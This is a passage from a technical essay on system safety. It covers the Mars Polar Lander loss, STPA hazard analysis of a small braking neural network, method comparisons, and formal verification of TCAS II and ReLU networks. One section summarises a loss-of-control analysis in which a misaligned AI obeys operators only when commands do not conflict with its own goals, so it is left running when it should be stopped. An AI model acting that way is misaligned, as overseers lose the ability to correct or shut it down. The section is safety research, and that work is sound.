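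The question applies both to the vehicle containing a neural network and to the network itself. In the vehicle, the network is one part among several, and the third assumption is plainly false because braking lowers the speed, which changes the network's next input. The assumption is more plausible inside the braking network, where values pass only forwards and each neuron follows the same formula whether anyone examines it alone or in place. This does not guarantee that conclusions about single neurons can be combined into a conclusion about what the network does, and researchers have had to test this by experiment.

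### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's best-known example of an accident without a failed part is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. The lander was supposed to slow down using the atmosphere, then a parachute, then descent engines. The engines had to stop as soon as the lander touched the ground, so each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown.

The legs unfolded while the lander was hanging from its parachute, about 4.8 km up according to Spaceflight Now. The jolt made the sensors briefly signal a landing. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* explains that the software accepted a signal as genuine if it lasted for two readings in a row. Its designers meant it to act on touchdown signals only near the ground, but it kept the false one in memory. It shut down the engines when it began to act on these signals, at about 40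 metres. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the surface at about 80 km/h.

This account is a reconstruction that no flight data confirm, because the lander was designed not to transmit from the last minutes before entry until it had landed. Tests of similar legs produced the false signal, and the review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory found the evidence compelling, but it could not exclude other causes, such as a damaged heat shield. Harwood, a space reporter, quotes an official as saying that "had everything else worked perfectly, this one would have gotten us".

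In Leveson's account, neither the legs nor the software failed. Sensor noise was normal and expected as the legs unfolded. The software engineers had been told that the signal meant a landing, and they wrote the program accordingly. They had also decided to start reading the sensors early, to spread the processor's work more evenly. The designers of the whole system had not accounted for how these reasonable choices would combine.

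Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) gave a different account, reporting that one more line of code would have prevented the crash and also blaming inadequate software testing. On this reading, the program was a defective part. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) supports both accounts. Engineers knew about the false signals, but neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for checking that the software could withstand them. Engineers also corrected the wiring after a leg test but never repeated the full test. The program therefore met its written requirements but not the needs of the mission, and whether it "failed" depends on which standard is used.

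Leveson is right that a search for broken parts could have missed this accident, but it's less clear that FMEA had to miss it. The doorbell's table has a row for a switch that closes by itself, and the equivalent row here would be "leg sensor signals touchdown in flight", with the effect "engines stop, lander crashes". An analyst could have written that row without knowing about the software's memory. The more likely mistake would have been to underestimate how often this happens, because a table of failures makes it easy to treat a false signal as a rare fault, when it was to be expected whenever the legs unfolded.

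Other cases are harder to fit into a table of parts. Car ferries in Washington State once came to a standstill because a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as every car on a ferry does. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes how an automatic system closed an outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare (the tower that burns off waste gas). This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst. Everyone involved believed that the liquid warming the reactor could not react with the catalyst. That had once been true, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had tested it again.

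These cases show that serious accidents can happen without any part failing, but they don't show how common such accidents are. Leveson accepts in her 2026 paper that component failures still cause many losses, and she gives no count to support her claim that losses without component failures are increasing.

### Wrong requirements, and what proof can't reveal

Leveson's fourth argument explains why the software so often works as intended in these accidents. She traces almost all software-related accidents to flawed requirements. Her paper on automotive systems distinguishes three ways reliable software can be unsafe. It can correctly do something that is dangerous for the system as a whole. Its requirements can leave out a behaviour that safety depends on. Or it can do things that nobody specified. An F-16 fighter was damaged on a runway when a test pilot gave the command to raise the landing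 gear and the computer raised it. The requirements should have included a check for weight on the wheels.

Testing a program against its requirements can't reveal such a flaw, and neither can formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. In a 2020 column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, Leveson wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith raised similar concerns in 1985. Leveson adds that nobody has a complete mathematical model of a complex physical system, so the requirements can't be proved right. Tony Hoare, one of the founders of formal methods, conceded in 1996 that programs didn't suffer much from the kind of problem his research was meant to solve.

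A proof that the lander's software met its requirements would have been a proof about the wrong requirements. That logical point seems unanswerable, but Leveson's historical claim is weaker. She says that in 40 years and hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen none in which programmers wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. This claim depends heavily on the word "complete", because after almost any accident an investigator can name a requirement that would have prevented it and say the requirements were incomplete without it. The lander's missing line of code, for example, can be described as a missing line in the requirements.

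The argument also allows for using formal methods to check the requirements themselves, not just to compare code with them. In a NASA study, *Software Safety Analysis of a Flight Guidance System*, analysts used fault trees to trace hazards to specific safety properties, then used model checking, an automatic search through a model's states, to find out whether the requirements had those properties. *Modeling And Specifying Requirements for Safety Critical Systems* (2013) reports an automatic check of 36 function definitions that found 17 missing cases. A check of 4,319 logical expressions for switching between modes found 57 instances where the requirements didn't determine which switch to make. People reading the documents had missed many such errors. But these tools can find gaps only among the conditions that somebody put into the model, so if the model of the lander's legs had left out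 false signals, no search would have found one.

Leveson's historical claim needs new evidence for neural networks. The accidents she studied come from industries where trained programmers worked from written requirements, often very carefully, so it isn't surprising that the remaining mistakes were in the requirements. A trained network isn't written from requirements in this way. The braking network violates its requirement to brake whenever s − d is at least 0.2, even though that requirement may be sound. With learned components, failing to meet a sound requirement may be the usual case, and formal verification can find this kind of error. Leveson herself has asked how anyone would assure that an AI component implements its safety requirements, a question she thinks matters little for ordinary software.

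Her point about requirements still applies too. A network could meet the braking requirement at every input and yet hit an obstacle on an icy road, where 0.2 is too late.

### Can the older methods represent interactions?

Leveson often says the traditional methods assume that accidents come from component failures, which is too strong for both fault trees and HAZOP. An event in a fault tree doesn't have to be a broken part. For example, the drawbridge that opens on command at the wrong moment comes from a fault tree handbook. In HAZOP, the hazard and operability study common in the chemical industry, a team goes through a plant asking what would happen if there were no flow, too much pressure or some other deviation. In her 2026 paper, Leveson calls HAZOP very powerful and acknowledges that it looks at deviations as well as failures.

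In a more detailed reply on a mailing list, *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, the specialist Peter Ladkin (2014) agrees that FMEA and fault trees, as aerospace companies usually practise them, miss things that matter. He cites a Boeing 777 that pitched without command after leaving Perth in 2005 because of a software error that the usual techniques had not identified and, in his view, never could. But he thinks engineers can do much better by improving their existing methods, above all by adding a check for completeness, which FMEA and fault trees lack.

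Ladkin's evidence comes from a pressure vessel that several textbooks use as an exercise. His group analysed the causes in its control loops, then converted the result mechanically into a fault tree. He considers that tree more complete than Leveson's and the one in the *Fault Tree Handbook*. A fault tree can therefore include interactions that somebody has already worked out, but the format doesn't help anyone find them, so part of Leveson's complaint still holds.

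Leveson's own method, STPA, isn't complete either. Ladkin reports that Daniel Jackson analysed an example from Leveson's book with Alloy, a language for checking formal models, and found things that STPA had not. A member of Ladkin's group then found more that Jackson seemed to have missed. Some problems may be beyond any of these methods. *Component Reliability and System Safety*, a later message on the same list, describes an incident in which a colleague forgot an agreed arrangement between two computer departments. The writer doubts that Leveson's approach would have changed the colleague's mind.

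The best comparison that Leveson cites concerns a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, a qualified HAZOP team studied its system for removing carbon dioxide and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because a valve cutoff was missing, a problem that none of the 436 actions covered. An STPA team less than half the size then studied the same system without knowing about the fire, and identified the problem in less than half the time. This is good evidence that STPA can find interactions that competent people using HAZOP overlook, though it comes from one plant and one fire. In their 2018 handbook, Leveson and Thomas claimed that STPA had found everything the older methods found, and more, in every comparison. By 2026, Leveson was saying that there were very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP and that most of the published ones were flawed.

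### Leveson on AI

Leveson's strongest statement about AI concerns nuclear weapons. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) argues that nuclear command systems have avoided catastrophe because their designers were very conservative, using simple mechanical devices to prevent accidental detonation and keeping software out. She would permit only the most rigorous development practices for future systems, which she takes to mean that "unassurable technologies like AI are prohibited". She doubts that anyone can make AI trustworthy enough in the foreseeable future, even with new methods of analysis.

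She applies the same caution to ordinary software, which she would replace with hardware wherever hardware is easier to assure. She doesn't argue separately that AI is unassurable, and none of her four arguments establishes it. The number of states rules out exhaustive testing, but TCAS II also has too many states to test exhaustively, and airlines fly with it. She probably considers AI unassurable because she trusts careful development from requirements to code, and training skips that process. That is a good reason to keep neural networks away from nuclear launch decisions, where a single error could be catastrophic and simpler equipment can do the job. It is a weaker reason to avoid them for detecting pedestrians, because nobody knows how to write a conventional program that does it well.

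Leveson's later statements are more measured, though they concern other uses. Her 2024 slides, *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, list extending STPA to machine learning among topics for new research. Her 2026 paper describes how plant operators now supervise automation instead of controlling equipment directly, and make mistakes because they are confused about its state. In the paper's only sentence on AI, she predicts that AI in process control "will exacerbate all of these problems".

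Some practitioners have applied her argument to learned systems. Negri (2026), who heads robotics safety at Amazon Robotics, told a workshop on her methods that classical standards assume that behaviour is fully specified, that engineers can list the faults, and that validation happens once. In his view, none of these assumptions holds for AI-driven robots in fleets of a million or more. His proposed alternative, based on STPA, was still in development.

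A panel of aviation experts from NASA and industry was more optimistic the year before. AIAA's *Myths Busted! AI Systems Are Not Inherently Unsafe* (2025) reports that they stressed clear requirements, traceability and functional hazard assessment, a traditional technique. Leveson would agree with the title, since she holds that no software is unsafe in itself and that only the system it controls can do harm. She and the panel disagree about whether engineers can show that a particular learned component does what its system needs.

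## Tracing hazards down from a loss when the controller is learned

Leveson proposes asking what the system requires of each controller, rather than analysing parts. Leveson and Thomas's handbook sets out the four steps of her method, STPA: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. On a vehicle that uses the braking network, the first three steps work much as on any other vehicle. The fourth is harder because the analyst has to examine the controller's assumptions about the world, and nobody has written those down for a network.

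### Losses and hazards

The analyst begins with the outcomes that stakeholders won't accept. Two are enough for this vehicle:

- L1: death or injury
- L2: damage to the vehicle or other property

So far the hazard has been that the vehicle approaches an obstacle without braking. STPA needs a broader one, because a vehicle that brakes too late is also in danger. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep the word "unsafe" out of their hazards, because it adds nothing until somebody says what it means. They also suggest grouping hazards if the list grows beyond about seven to ten. Two will do here:

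- H1: the vehicle is too close to an obstacle ahead to stop in time (leads to L1 and L2)
- H2: the vehicle slows so sharply that traffic behind can't avoid it (leads to L1 and L2)

The analyst gets the first safety constraints by inverting the hazards. The vehicle must stay far enough from obstacles to stop in time, and it must not slow so sharply that traffic behind can't avoid it. Following the handbook, the analyst also writes constraints that apply once prevention has failed. If the vehicle is already too close, something must detect this and make the collision less severe.

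H2 already shows a gap in the requirements. The network only has to brake whenever s − d is at least 0.2, so a network that always braked would comply.

### The control structure

Next the analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, each of which sends commands to whatever it controls and gets feedback in return. Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues (2016), in *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), list four things that a controller must have: a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to find out the system's state, and a model of the system. For the vehicle, a simple control structure looks like this:

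| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development team | Network | Training data, new weights | Test results, reports from the road |
| Driver | Vehicle | Brake, accelerate, switch automatic braking off | View of the road, dashboard |
| Network | Brakes | Brake or don't brake | Speed s, distance d |

Drawing the structure is useful partly because it shows what is missing. Here, the network and the driver get no feedback on whether the brakes have responded to a command. Heimdahl and colleagues found a similar gap in a specification for an aircraft's flight guidance system, which works out how the aircraft should pitch and roll. A lamp was meant to show the pilots that the autopilot was on, but it lit up when the guidance system received the command to switch the autopilot on, whether or not the autopilot had engaged. The autopilot sent no signal back. An FMEA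 of the lamp could have listed a burnt-out bulb without identifying the missing feedback.

### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst goes through the commands one at a time. STPA defines four ways a command can be unsafe, and for each way the analyst looks for a context in which the command would lead to a hazard.

| Way of being unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
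| Not given | The network gives no brake command when the vehicle is going fast for its distance from an obstacle | H1 |
| Given | The network commands hard braking when the road ahead is clear and a car is close behind | H2 |
| Mistimed | The network commands braking only when the vehicle is already too close to stop | H1 |
| Wrong duration | The network ends the brake command while the vehicle is still approaching the obstacle | H1 |

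The context matters most, since braking is neither safe nor unsafe in itself.

The row on timing shows that the network's known fault is braking late, rather than not braking at all. At speed 1 and distance 0.7, the network should brake but doesn't. The vehicle keeps moving, though, so the distance d keeps falling. At speed 1, h1 is 1 − d and h2 is d, so the output is 1 − 2d, which is above 0 only when d is below 0.5. The network is required to brake from a distance of 0.8, so it brakes only after the vehicle has covered another 0.3 of the sensor's range at top speed. Whether the vehicle hits the obstacle depends on how good its brakes are.

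The row on duration shows a fault in the requirement. Suppose a distance of 0 means contact. At speed 0.15 and distance 0, s − d is 0.15, below 0.2, so the requirement doesn't apply. A network could therefore meet the requirement at every input, yet release the brakes near the end and roll into the obstacle at 15% of top speed. The network in the example happens to brake there, but a retrained version might not, and checks against the requirement wouldn't detect the change.

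### Loss scenarios and the resulting constraints

The last step asks why each unsafe control action might happen, and also why a correct command might have no effect.

A false reading is one possible cause. Suppose the vehicle is at speed 0.8 with an obstacle at distance 0.3. The network should brake, and with correct readings it does. If the sensor picks up a car further ahead and reports 0.7, then h1 = 0.1, h2 = 0.5 and y = −0.4, so the vehicle doesn't brake. The readings could also be correct but old. Even with correct, current readings, the weights could give the wrong answer, as at speed 1 and distance 0.7.

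A correct brake command can fail because of a leaking brake line, which an FMEA would also find. It can also fail when no part is broken, because the road is icy or because the driver is pressing the accelerator and the vehicle's designers gave the accelerator priority.

From scenarios like these the analyst writes more detailed constraints:

- Braking must begin early enough for the vehicle to stop short of the obstacle on the surface it is driving on.
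- Braking must continue until the vehicle has stopped or the obstacle has gone.
- The vehicle must not brake hard when nothing ahead requires it.
- The network must not act on readings older than a set limit.
- If the brakes don't respond to a command, the vehicle must detect this and warn the driver.
- The development team must test every new version, including retrained ones, at high speeds and long distances.

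This is a much better specification than "brake whenever s − d is at least 0.2". It also shows that retraining can't solve the whole problem. The network has no input for road grip, so to stop in time on ice, it would have to brake just as early on dry roads, often unnecessarily. An engineer who looked only at the weights would be unlikely to notice this.

### What the controller takes to be true

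Many STPA scenarios depend on the process model, the controller's internal representation of the thing it controls. The Mars Polar Lander's software, for example, stored a value meaning "landed" while the lander was still in the air. An analyst can find such a value in a program and ask what might make it wrong. If the controller is a pilot, the analyst can ask the pilot what they believe about the aircraft's state.

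At speed 1 and distance 0.7, the braking network contains the values h1 = 0.3 and h2 = 0.7, neither of which is labelled "obstacle far away" or "no danger". Because the network has only two neurons, an analyst can show with a little algebra that it never brakes when d is 0.5 or more, whatever the speed. The analyst might summarise this by saying that the network treats the far half of the range as harmless, but that description isn't stored anywhere in the network. An analyst usually can't do the algebra for a network with millions of weights.

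Different errors need different remedies. A conventional controller that fails to brake needs better information if it had the wrong distance, or a better rule if it had the right one. When a camera-based network fails to brake for a pedestrian, an analyst using STPA can't tell whether the network failed to register the person, misjudged the distance, or registered both correctly and still gave the wrong output.

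### Extending the analysis into training and into the layers

In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Only two modelled the development process as well as the system in operation, and none looked inside a learned component. Qi and colleagues proposed an extension, DeepSTPA, to cover both. It adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, and treats the network's layers as elements of the control structure.

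The worked example for DeepSTPA is an automatic emergency brake run by a deep reinforcement learning network, which learns by trial and error in simulation to collect as much reward as possible. Ordinary STPA readily finds that the network might not give the correct braking signal. DeepSTPA traces this back to the developers, who might design an incomplete reward function. If the reward penalises collisions but leaves out some secondary goal, the network may learn to neglect that goal. This part of the extension is useful because people write reward functions for a purpose and can review and correct them.

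Qi and colleagues exaggerate when they say that the original STPA can't identify errors of this kind. Leveson and Thomas count development processes, management and regulation as forms of control, so an analyst can put the training team in the diagram without a new method, as in the table above. But most analysts in the survey hadn't included the training team, and DeepSTPA at least makes it hard to forget to include it.

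The analysis of layers is less convincing. One of its unsafe control actions is that a convolutional layer, which scans an image through a small window, uses too large a window or step size and passes on too little information. That is a developer's design choice, and the analysis of the development process could have included it. Another unsafe control action is a gap between the network's estimate of the reward for an action and the true maximum, which is nearly the same as the network being wrong. The proposed causes include poor generalisation and infrequent rewards during training, and the remedies include more varied training data and extra reward signals. This is standard advice for almost any reinforcement learning project, and an engineer can't use it to work out in which situations this particular brake will fail.

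Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA. Their evidence is a table in which they rate their own method as identifying hazards "comprehensively" and STPA as doing so "partially". They used another group's earlier analysis of a minimal automatic brake as the baseline. They didn't test whether either analysis predicted real failures, and they acknowledge that DeepSTPA takes more time and is harder to use.

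### Drawing the boundary around people

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, took a different route. Their guideline, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), leaves the inside of the model alone and draws the system's boundaries around the processes of building and using it. Their reason is that developers control the data and the design but not what a model learns from them. They tried STPA on three systems:

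| System | Type of model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies, in the Netherlands | Linear regression | A doctor |
| Insulin dosing for people with diabetes, in Canada | Reinforcement learning | The algorithm |
| Image generation for film storyboards | Large generative model | An artist |

Rismani and colleagues drew nine control diagrams, three for each system, and found that all four steps carried over, though some needed more change than others. The losses had to be broader than those listed for aircraft, and for the image generator they included loss of creativity and of diversity. The control structures had to allow for shifting roles. For example, the sepsis warning system only advises doctors, but if a hospital requires them to act on its warnings, the system in effect controls them. The step of identifying unsafe control actions needed the least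 change.

The search for loss scenarios produced a class described as unique to AI, in which a system's capabilities change through retraining, an update or a wider range of uses while its safeguards stay the same. This class may not be unique to AI, since ordinary software also gets updates, and the catalyst at Moerdijk changed over the years without anyone testing it again. But a software update usually changes the lines that somebody edited, whereas retraining can change a network's behaviour anywhere. For example, a new version of the braking network might brake earlier at high speed but miss some slow approaches that the old one handled. A driver who had learned when to trust the old version would then be wrong about when to trust the new one, even though nobody had made a mistake that a parts list would show.

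The studies also found problems that testing the model would miss. Teams often train models on datasets that other people collected years earlier, and have no way to report problems back to them. A doctor who doesn't understand why the sepsis alarm has sounded may order the wrong test. These findings are plausible, and people can act on them. But the evidence that PHASE works is thin. Its lead author carried out all three analyses and checked them against published research and with experts, but didn't compare the results with those of another method.

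### When a person is the controller and the AI is controlled

The network is the controller in the braking example, but in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) the controller is a person and the AI is part of what that person controls, as when a company's staff oversee an AI service. STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, treats every accident as a failure to keep a system within its safety constraints, so it is a natural framework for analysing how people might lose control of advanced AI.

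In one of their examples, which concerns an off switch, the unsafe control action is that the operators leave the AI running when they should stop it. In one scenario, the AI's goals differ from those its designers intended, and it complies with commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals. The operators wrongly assume that it will obey. In other scenarios, the AI works faster than the operators can follow, or regulators haven't set any constraints because AI development has moved too fast for them. Barrett and colleagues arrange the scenarios in two tables. One, for people who run such systems, goes from the hazard back to characteristics of the AI, and the other, for people who might regulate them, goes from the characteristics to the hazard. They try the scheme on AI agents that monitor chats for an intelligence agency.

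When a person is in control, the process model is at least partly readable, because an analyst can ask operators what they expect the AI to do. But the analyst still has to know something about the AI to check whether the operators are right. An analyst can easily write "The AI's goals differ from the intended ones" in a table, but STPA offers no way to check whether this is true of a given system. Barrett and colleagues don't try to solve the problem of giving an AI the right goals, and they leave out systems in which an AI is itself the controller. They regard it as an open question whether the framework would apply to AI far more capable than today's. They suggest that even if no control structure could contain such an AI, modelling one might help designers see that they shouldn't build it.

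### Whether STPA finds more than the older methods

The most quoted figure in STPA's favour comes from Heimdahl and colleagues, who report that STPA found three times as many safety issues in the flight guidance requirements as a fault tree analysis did. They compared 70 recommendations from their STPA with 23 basic events in a fault tree published by other researchers.

These are different units, because one event in the tree, such as "FGS sends incorrect values" (FGS is the flight guidance system), could lead to a dozen recommendations. Many of the 70 also resemble each other. For one cockpit switch after another, the analysts noted that the conditions for selecting and deselecting a mode must exclude each other. The specification also left out fault detection and recovery by design, so some of the gaps, such as what happens after a loss of power, may have been intentional. The ratio of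 three to one therefore means very little. The finding about the autopilot lamp is better evidence, because it is a specific and dangerous flaw. It's also impressive that the analysts found it despite their limited experience with this kind of software.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, ran a fairer test. They gave 21 students written instructions and had them apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. The students identified a larger number of distinct software safety requirements with STPA but took longer, and they found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. The experiment counted requirements without weighing their importance, and students may not use FMEA as well as engineers who have used it for 20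 years. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also built a software tool for STPA, so they weren't entirely neutral.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, got a less favourable result for STPA on a system close to the braking example, a forward collision avoidance system that warns the driver and then brakes. One researcher had already analysed it with STPA. A second, with long industrial experience of FMEA, then applied that method without seeing the STPA results. STPA gave 22 hazards and FMEA gave 21, many of which would count as unsafe control actions or causes in the handbook's terms. Sulaman and colleagues report 30 distinct hazards, of which both methods found 13, only STPA found 9 and only FMEA found 8. However, their table matches two of STPA's hazards to two FMEA hazards each, so 11 of STPA's hazards, rather than 9, have no counterpart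 in the FMEA.

FMEA found eight hazards that STPA missed, which doesn't fit the handbook's claim that STPA had always found everything the older methods did. STPA did give more detailed causes, especially for delayed or corrupted signals. Neither method found any hazards from human error, although the system warns a driver and waits for a response. The STPA analyst also rated a missing collision warning as "negligible", because the automatic brakes would prevent the crash if everything else worked. STPA is largely meant to question assumptions of that kind, so its results depend on who applies it. Because each method had only one analyst, the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst.

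Other studies favour STPA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* rates it above functional hazard analysis, which asks what happens when a function goes wrong. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, describe a larger trial. Specialists from American, European and Brazilian aviation authorities, the UN's civil aviation body and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed by the standard methods. The organisers then compared both sets of findings with problems that had emerged in operation, which neither group had known about. The specialists had found real flaws that the earlier teams had missed.

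That is a good design, because the flaws were real and the participants didn't know the answers. Most participants also believed that STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice. Their belief is weaker evidence, because the causes of the 737 MAX crashes were already well known. Thomas also co-developed STPA.

STPA probably finds interactions and missing requirements that the older methods tend to miss, but it doesn't replace them. Sulaman and colleagues' results suggest that a team with the resources for both should use both. The case for using STPA on neural networks rests more on argument than on data, because none of the three studies that counted findings involved a learned controller.

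### A badly executed analysis

STPA can also fail badly in practice. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) describe their audit of a government project that had applied STPA to an important information system for several years without producing the expected results. They scored the project against J3307, an STPA standard that the engineering body SAE published in March 2025, rating each of 70 items from 0 ("not addressed") to 3 ("fully addressed").

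| Score | Items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 |

The team was highly educated and used STPA's vocabulary, but it had skipped most of the work those terms refer to. Thomas and Young blame the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training, and a plan for reviews and quality control. They note in the team's defence that the standard didn't exist when the project began. For comparison, they cite a US Air Force team with training and a facilitator that took one to two weeks to apply STPA before the flight test of an aircraft flown by AI.

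This appears to conflict with Sulaman and colleagues, who thought that STPA didn't need very experienced analysts. Both can be true if filling in the tables is easy and choosing the right contexts is hard. But if every disappointing result is blamed on poor execution, no result could count against the method. Poor execution is a credible explanation here, because a project with 57 zeros had hardly applied STPA. It would be less credible for a project that scored well and still missed a serious hazard, and an audit of one project can't show how often that happens.

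### No probability and no guarantee of completeness

Even a well-executed STPA doesn't estimate how likely a loss is. Harkleroad (2013), in a review for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, described it as a qualitative method that could help ensure that later calculations of likelihood cover the right hazards. Leveson and Thomas defend the omission by arguing that probabilities make sense only for random failures, and that failures of software and people aren't random. This is only partly right for a fixed network. It gives the same output every time it receives the same input, but the inputs it meets on the road vary, so its failure rate there is meaningful and testers can estimate it. The maker of a million cars needs such an estimate to decide whether late braking at top speed is more urgent than needless braking in traffic. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking findings by the losses they lead to, but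 in this example both hazards lead to the same two losses.

STPA also does not prove that its list is complete. The four ways for a command to be unsafe seem to cover every possibility, since a command is either absent or present, and if present it can come at the wrong time or last for the wrong time. But the contexts are open-ended, and an analyst who doesn't think of ice will leave out the scenario that involves it. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no hazard analysis technique they know of, including STPA, can guarantee finding every hazard.

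STPA produces constraints that someone can then check. For example, "braking must begin early enough for the vehicle to stop" applies to every speed and distance the vehicle might encounter, but STPA does not determine whether a given set of weights satisfies it.

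## The view that proof can cover every state without visiting each one

Leveson uses TCAS II, the aircraft collision avoidance system, to show that nobody can test every state of a program. Her research group wrote the system's 400-page specification in a notation precise enough for a computer to analyse. In *Model Checking Large Software Specifications* (1998), Chan, Anderson and colleagues translated about 30% of that specification into the input language of a checking program. Their model had about 1.4 × 10^65 states. A computer visiting a billion states a second would need more than 10^48 years to visit them all, but the longest check took about six and a half minutes on a workstation with 128 megabytes of memory.

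The program was this fast because it analysed whole sets of states at once instead of checking each state individually. Researchers have since developed methods that do the same for neural networks.

### How a checker handles 10^65 states

A condition such as "altitude below 1,000 feet" describes an enormous set of states in a few words, and the description stays just as short if the altimeter reads in inches instead of feet. A symbolic model checker works with such conditions. To find out whether a system can reach an unsafe state, it starts with a condition that describes all the unsafe states. It then computes a condition describing all the states that could lead to one of them in a single step, adds those states to the set, and repeats until the set stops growing. If the final set includes a state in which the system can start, the system can reach an unsafe state, and the checker prints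 a sequence of steps that leads there. Otherwise, every state the system can reach is safe. Like a fault tree, this method works backwards from the unwanted event, but within the model it doesn't depend on an analyst thinking of the causes.

Chan and colleagues' checker stored its conditions as binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram tests the bits of a number in a fixed order and ends at yes or no. An altitude stored in 15 bits has 32,768 possible values, so a full decision tree for it would have 32,768 endings. The diagram merges any identical parts of the tree. For example, whether the altitude is below 16,384 depends only on the first bit, so the diagram for that condition has a single test.

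The order of the questions can greatly affect the size of the diagram. To test whether two 15-bit altitudes are equal, a diagram that compares them bit by bit needs only a few dozen questions. If it goes through all the bits of the first altitude before reaching the second, it needs a separate branch for each of the 32,768 values. Chan and colleagues ran into this problem early on, when adding one bit to their variables sometimes raised the checking time from 10 minutes to more than 10 hours. After they changed how the numbers were encoded, they could expand altitudes from 4 bits to 15 and rates of climb from 3 bits to 13. The state space grew from about 10^40 to 10^65, while the running time less than tripled. How hard a system is to check therefore depends less on the number of states than on whether the relevant sets have short descriptions.

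The checks confirmed some properties and refuted others. TCAS II is not supposed to advise a pilot to descend below 1,000 feet, and the part of the logic that Chan and colleagues checked met this requirement. It could, however, wrongly advise a faster descent below 1,450 feet because of a typing error, > instead of ≤, which the researchers had already noticed while translating. The checks also revealed a more worrying fault that was new to them. The system could advise the pilot to climb while displaying a target rate of at least 1,500 feet a minute downwards. This happened if it first advised a descent, then a faster descent, and then reversed its advice because the other aircraft had moved.

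These were requirements errors, which Leveson regards as the source of almost all software-related accidents, so formal methods can help with the problem that concerns her most. They were in preliminary versions of the specification, mainly one from March 1993, and Chan and colleagues did not know whether later versions still had them.

Multiplication was the main obstacle. A small diagram can represent a condition such as 2a + 3b > c, but mathematicians have proved that no order of questions gives a small diagram for conditions that multiply two variables, such as "rate × time > distance". Two functions in the specification multiplied or divided measured values, so Chan and colleagues let the functions' results take any value. A property that holds for every possible result also holds for the correct one, but this method can raise false alarms. They got false alarms from another simplification,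 a crude model of the other aircraft that let its advice change in ways the specification forbids. They also had no model of the pilots or of how aircraft move, so they couldn't check whether two aircraft would stay apart if both pilots followed the advice.

### Bounds on a network's output

Neural networks do far more arithmetic than TCAS II, and their verifiers usually describe sets by ranges and linear inequalities instead of diagrams of bits. ReLU networks suit this approach because training has fixed every weight, so the network multiplies variables only by constants.

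The simplest method is to calculate the range of each neuron in turn. Take the braking network in the region where it must brake, so s − d is between 0.2 and 1. There, s + d − 1 lies between −0.8 (at speed 0.2 and distance 0) and 0.8 (at speed 1 and distance 0.8). This gives

h1 between 0.2 and 1

h2 between 0 and 0.8

y = h1 − h2 between 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and 1 − 0 = 1

The vehicle brakes only if y is above 0, so these intervals don't show whether it brakes everywhere in the region. Either y falls to 0 or below somewhere in it, or the intervals are too wide.

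The intervals are often too pessimistic, because the method treats the neurons as if they varied independently. In a smaller region, with speeds from 0.6 to 0.9 and distances from 0.1 to 0.4, h1 is at least 0.2 and h2 is at most 0.3, so the intervals guarantee only that y is at least −0.1. But h1 reaches its minimum when the speed is 0.6 and h2 reaches its maximum when the speed is 0.9, so the two can't happen at the same time.

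A linear bound avoids some of this pessimism by keeping s and d in the formula. The input to h2 in the smaller region, which can be called x, runs from −0.3 to 0.3. Over that range the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its two ends, so h2 is at most 0.5x + 0.15. Substituting this into the formula for y gives

y ≥ (s − d) − 0.5(s + d − 1) − 0.15 = 0.5s − 1.5d + 0.35

The right-hand side is smallest at speed 0.6 and distance 0.4, where it equals 0.05. That is above 0, so the vehicle brakes everywhere in the smaller region. The true minimum of y there is 0.2, so even the linear bound gives away something. For any ReLU neuron whose input runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is

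ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l)

In a deep network the verifier makes this kind of substitution layer by layer, and the small losses accumulate.

### Splitting into cases

When the bounds don't settle the question, a verifier can split the problem into cases and calculate bounds for each, a method called branch and bound. A natural split for a ReLU network is whether a neuron is on or off, because the neuron's formula is linear in each case.

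In the full region where the vehicle must brake, the first neuron is always on, which leaves two cases. If h2 is off, y = s − d, which is at least 0.2, so the vehicle brakes. If h2 is on,

y = (s − d) − (s + d − 1) = 1 − 2d

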